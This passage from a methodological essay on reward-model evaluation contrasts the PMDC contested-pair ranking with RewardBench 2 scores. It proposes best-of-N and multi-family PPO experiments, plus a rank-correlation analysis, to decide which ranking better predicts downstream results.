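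The paper reports no comparison with 4,500 randomly chosen pairs judged by the same oracle, so it is unclear whether selecting contested pairs helped or whether any additional preference data would have done as well. In the RewardExplainer experiment, ordinary pairs alone accounted for most of the improvement. The reward model that the researchers fine-tuned was also a weak starting point, scoring about ten points below ArmoRM's 66.5 on RewardBench 2.

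Using RewardBench 2 to measure success has another problem. If its scores are reliable enough to show that contested pairs improve a reward model, they are also evidence that V2-Llama-3.1-8B is a good reward model. If the scores mostly reflect overfitting, a small increase is weak evidence that the contested pairs helped.

### An experiment that would decide

An evaluator could investigate the contradiction without collecting new verdicts by running PMDC's selection on RewardBench 2 and using the existing labels instead of an oracle. Outside the ties domain, RewardBench 2 has 1,763 prompts, each with one right and three wrong answers, which gives 5,289 labelled response pairs to select from. If the V2 models still came last, the selection of extreme pairs would be the likely cause. If they came first, the cause would more likely be the oracle or the content of PMDC's pool.

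Two further checks would help separate the explanations, since each explanation predicts a different pattern of results for the V2 models. In the first, people from varied backgrounds would judge a sample of the V2 models' original contested pairs. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4 would judge a random sample of all pairs on which two reward models choose different answers.

| Main cause of the low rank | Best-of-N on new tasks | Contested pairs judged by other people | Random disagreements judged by Claude |
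|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to fixed tests | Poor | Still lose | Still lose |
| The oracle's taste | Good | Do better | Still lose |
| The selection of extreme pairs | Good, at least for small N | Still lose | Do better |

To decide which ranking is more useful, an evaluator would have to compare both with how well all ten reward models perform in best-of-N and in training. Best-of-N should come first because it only requires the ten models to score a shared set of answers. Malik and colleagues used a suitable design, with 16 answers per prompt from a fairly weak language model. They also tried stronger language models, but too many of the 16 answers were correct for the choice of reward model to make much difference.

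The tasks should include problems with verifiable solutions as well as open-ended requests. Verifiable problems alone would favour RewardBench 2, which mostly tests correctness. People who took no part in either project should judge the responses to open-ended requests, since using Claude Sonnet 4 again could repeat any bias in PMDC's ranking.

Training is harder to test fairly because the ten reward models come from several families, and any language model used for the test will be related to some of them. That relationship can matter more than the reward model's accuracy. In one of Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, a reward model from a different branch of the Llama family than the language model scored 72.9 on RewardBench 2 but raised the language model's average score only from 54.1 to 54.5. A reward model from the language model's own branch scored 49.8 on RewardBench 2 but raised the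 average to 60.2.

An evaluator would therefore need language models from at least three families, and several runs for each pair of reward model and language model to average out random variation. Testing ten reward models with three language models and three runs per pair would take 90 training runs. At hundreds of GPU-hours per run, that is expensive but possible for a large laboratory.

With ten reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 before it is unlikely to be due to chance. The two rankings differ so much that they can't both be good predictors of the same results. If the correlation between them is −0.2 and one correlates with the results at 0.8, the other can correlate with those results at 0.43 at most. One ranking could still be better at predicting best-of-N results and the other at predicting training results, in which case a developer should use the one that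 fits the intended use.
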